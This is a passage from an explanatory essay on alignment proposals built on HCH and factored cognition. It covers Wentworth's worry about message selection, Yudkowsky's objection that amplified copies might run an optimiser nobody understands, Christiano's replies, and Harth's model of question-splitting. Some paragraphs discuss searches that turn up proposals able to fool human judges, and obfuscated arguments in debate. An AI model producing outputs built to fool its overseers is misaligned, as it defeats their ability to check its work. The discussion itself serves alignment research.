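This can happen even when everyone means well, because each person passes on what seems most important. Wentworth adds that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without really meaning to, and that an answer without its counter-evidence is likely to spread further.

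One commenter thought HCH was especially vulnerable because its members rarely check anything against the world. He proposed a tree of people in a science laboratory, who could run experiments on many of the sub-questions. A claim that the vans often catch fire might spread quickly up the committee's tree, but it would be less likely to get far if someone along the way could call the fire service.

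Wentworth said he would be "a lot more optimistic" with experiments. He thought copies of himself would watch for this kind of selection and would probably cope, though he wasn't sure. He was much more pessimistic about most other people. He thought most of them probably imagine that a society of their own copies would avoid the failures of real societies, and that most of them are wrong.

Shah accepted that selection of this kind could become a major problem, but knew of no good evidence that it makes teams useless. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano had already named it among the pressures he was struggling with, and said he saw plausible ways to deal with them. Nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is. Li and colleagues' terrorist mystery offers little guidance, since its chain was far too short for thousands of messages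 to compete.

### Inventing an optimiser in one day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more basic objection in 2018, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. It concerns capability amplification, Christiano's term for combining agents into something more capable while keeping their good intentions. Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name a task that such a system could never do.

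Yudkowsky imagined many copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for at most one day, which is long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without calculating the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that could replace the mathematics. Someone who has never studied calculus can get some idea of a second derivative from the way a car accelerates. But he doubted that any such picture would let a person use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, or that a person without calculus would ever come up with one.

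A tree with pointers can carry out any computation, so the copies could in principle run a program that makes the discovery for them. But Yudkowsky argued that their good intentions would then no longer guide the result. He compared the copies to the man in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Even if the room understands Chinese, the man inside can't use the language to order the food he likes. Likewise, people who don't understand an optimiser, or the plans that use it, can't tell whether it is doing good or harm.

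If the copies have to understand what they are doing, they may be limited to ideas that one of them can grasp in a day, but if they don't have to, they may be running something dangerous. Yudkowsky saw no way to avoid both problems.

Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on good parts to add up to a good whole. In his view, systems go wrong because something in them is pushing towards a bad result, and he wanted to make the group more capable without introducing such a push. He agreed that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that amplification would then have failed. Avoiding this depended on whether mental work can be split, which he hoped to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

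Yudkowsky also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, so an AI system able to stand in for the copies would already be dangerously capable. This objection doesn't apply to a tree of real people. Christiano agreed that he couldn't count on perfect imitation and would need other safeguards. A later commenter thought progress in language models had made the objection look much weaker than it did in 2018.

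### How long does each person need?

In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, could match one scientist who thinks for a year. His questioner thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their time adds up to about 190 years. To do so, they would have to become "human transistors", parts of a machine that none of them understands.

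A scientist with a week may have enough time to read a good summary of what earlier scientists found and then add something, but one with ten minutes would spend all of it reading. Another commenter worried that even a week could be too short for difficult science, because each scientist would spend it catching up and then vanish, leaving the next one to start reading.

Christiano's solution is to divide the knowledge as well as the work. One answerer could know the first condition a theory must satisfy, and another the second, while others refer to "the theory that meets both" without knowing either condition in detail. He thought this would work for anything people can state formally, including calculus, which Yudkowsky had used as an example. People reach the same conclusions faster by intuition, but the formal rules are enough if there is plenty of labour.

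Christiano suggested handling flashes of insight by searching through many proposals and having other people judge them. The search may turn up a proposal that fools the judges, and he hoped to guard against this by giving the judges a much larger tree than the search. That might be enough for an idea that is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as the trick in Euclid's proof about prime numbers. It is less clear how the approach would work for an idea whose value shows only after someone has used it for months.

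A commenter on Wentworth's essay, who had worked on many engineering teams, described knowledge that is hard to pass around. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but in his experience they have to constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each had a tenth of the time. He often checked the specifications of lasers and chips, sketched algorithms and asked what users really needed. He wasn't the best person for any of these jobs, but it helped to know about all of them, because sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to switch to a different algorithm.

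In a strict question tree, the person with the laser question might only be able to reply that no suitable laser exists. A better reply would be that one exists if the algorithm can tolerate more noise, and the person who asked could then ask about algorithms. To give that reply, the answerer must know that there is an algorithm and that somebody could change it. The inspection command in Ought's taxonomy would let them find out, but inspecting other parts of the tree takes time, and the answerer starts to need the broad knowledge that the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

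Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could split a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces. He hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When someone asked two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier questions, such as problems in physics, but said it was "much slower" than he had hoped. He invited people to check again a year later and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him. That same year, he and Barnes reported that obfuscated arguments had caused trouble in their debates about physics.

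Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano answering that he would return to more foundational research. In 2022, Wentworth wrote that Christiano had basically done so. This change of direction is some evidence that the results were disappointing, but people also move on from ideas they still think could work.

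### One person also thinks in pieces

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, questioned the contrast between a tree and a single mind. He argues that thinking consists largely of asking oneself smaller questions and answering them. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head will probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what she enjoys, then what she has complained about lately. If Harth is right, splitting questions can't be what makes a tree weaker than a person who thinks for a hundred years.

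He attributes the difference to how often each can switch between asking and answering. The lone thinker can do so millions of times, and each answer may suggest a better question. An answerer with an hour gets much better answers, because a whole tree works on each one, but can ask only a few questions.

In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c of what they already have, so t answers multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is one half, an answerer who asks six sub-questions ends up with about 11 times their original understanding. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question needs almost 4,900 questions to catch up. At ten seconds per question, the lone thinker catches up in less than 14 hours and is ahead from then on.

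These numbers only illustrate the argument. Under the same assumptions, a month of full-time thinking would multiply a person's understanding more than a trillion times, which is absurd. But the model explains why more helpers might not be enough. If a question takes 1,000 rounds of asking and answering before anyone can see what matters, an answerer with time for six rounds will fail even if all six answers are perfect.

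Harth doubts that the answerer can get around this difficulty by asking a helper which question to ask next, because the best next question usually depends on what the answerer has learned so far. Working out the perfect questions in advance may be about as hard as solving the problem itself. For example, he had to write two of his early essays to discover that they answered the wrong questions.

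People in a tree also have to put everything they pass to each other into words. If helpers work for 1,000 hours and send back a page, whoever reads it hasn't had those 1,000 hours of experience. The helpers may also leave out the most valuable thing they found because they weren't asked about it. A concept that became central to Harth's essays apparently began as a footnote. Pointers make such material easier to recover, but someone has to suspect that it is there.

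Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people, working for at most 30 minutes each in a structure like strong HCH, solving the hardest exercise in a textbook on a subject new to them. The prediction has held, but mostly because nobody seems to have tried this, and Ought has since stopped its experiments with people.

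Harth was more hopeful about debate, because the AI debaters can work out a good way to split the question beforehand and the judge only has to follow it. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to check one line of its algebra. He found the results on obfuscated arguments discouraging because this advantage disappears if the debaters don't know where an argument goes wrong.

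### Objections that apply to a town committee

The defence Wei Dai offered for HCH doesn't cover the committee, because its members have different interests and little time. Wentworth's complaint about companies therefore fully applies to them.

The members have less to fear from persuasive messages, because seven answerers produce few of them and the chair can read every reply in full. A vivid story about a stranded passenger could still distract them from the average waiting time, but they can check a claim like that by timing some vans.

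Yudkowsky worries about running a program that nobody understands. That problem hardly arises here, because there are only two splits and the chair knows what the answers are for. It would become more serious if the town put the question to thousands of strangers who each saw one piece. Companies usually don't go that far. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that executives have a fairly good idea of the whole plan, even if they miss most of the detail.

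The committee also doesn't have to split everything. If one part of the question is hard to divide, Pat can spend a month studying it whole. Two members whose questions turn out to be linked can meet and talk. Suppose the problem is long waits for people with hospital appointments. The best answer might be to keep one fixed bus route to the hospital. Neither the member studying van costs nor the one studying van waiting times would have a reason to suggest this, but someone who had read both reports and knew the town might easily think of it.
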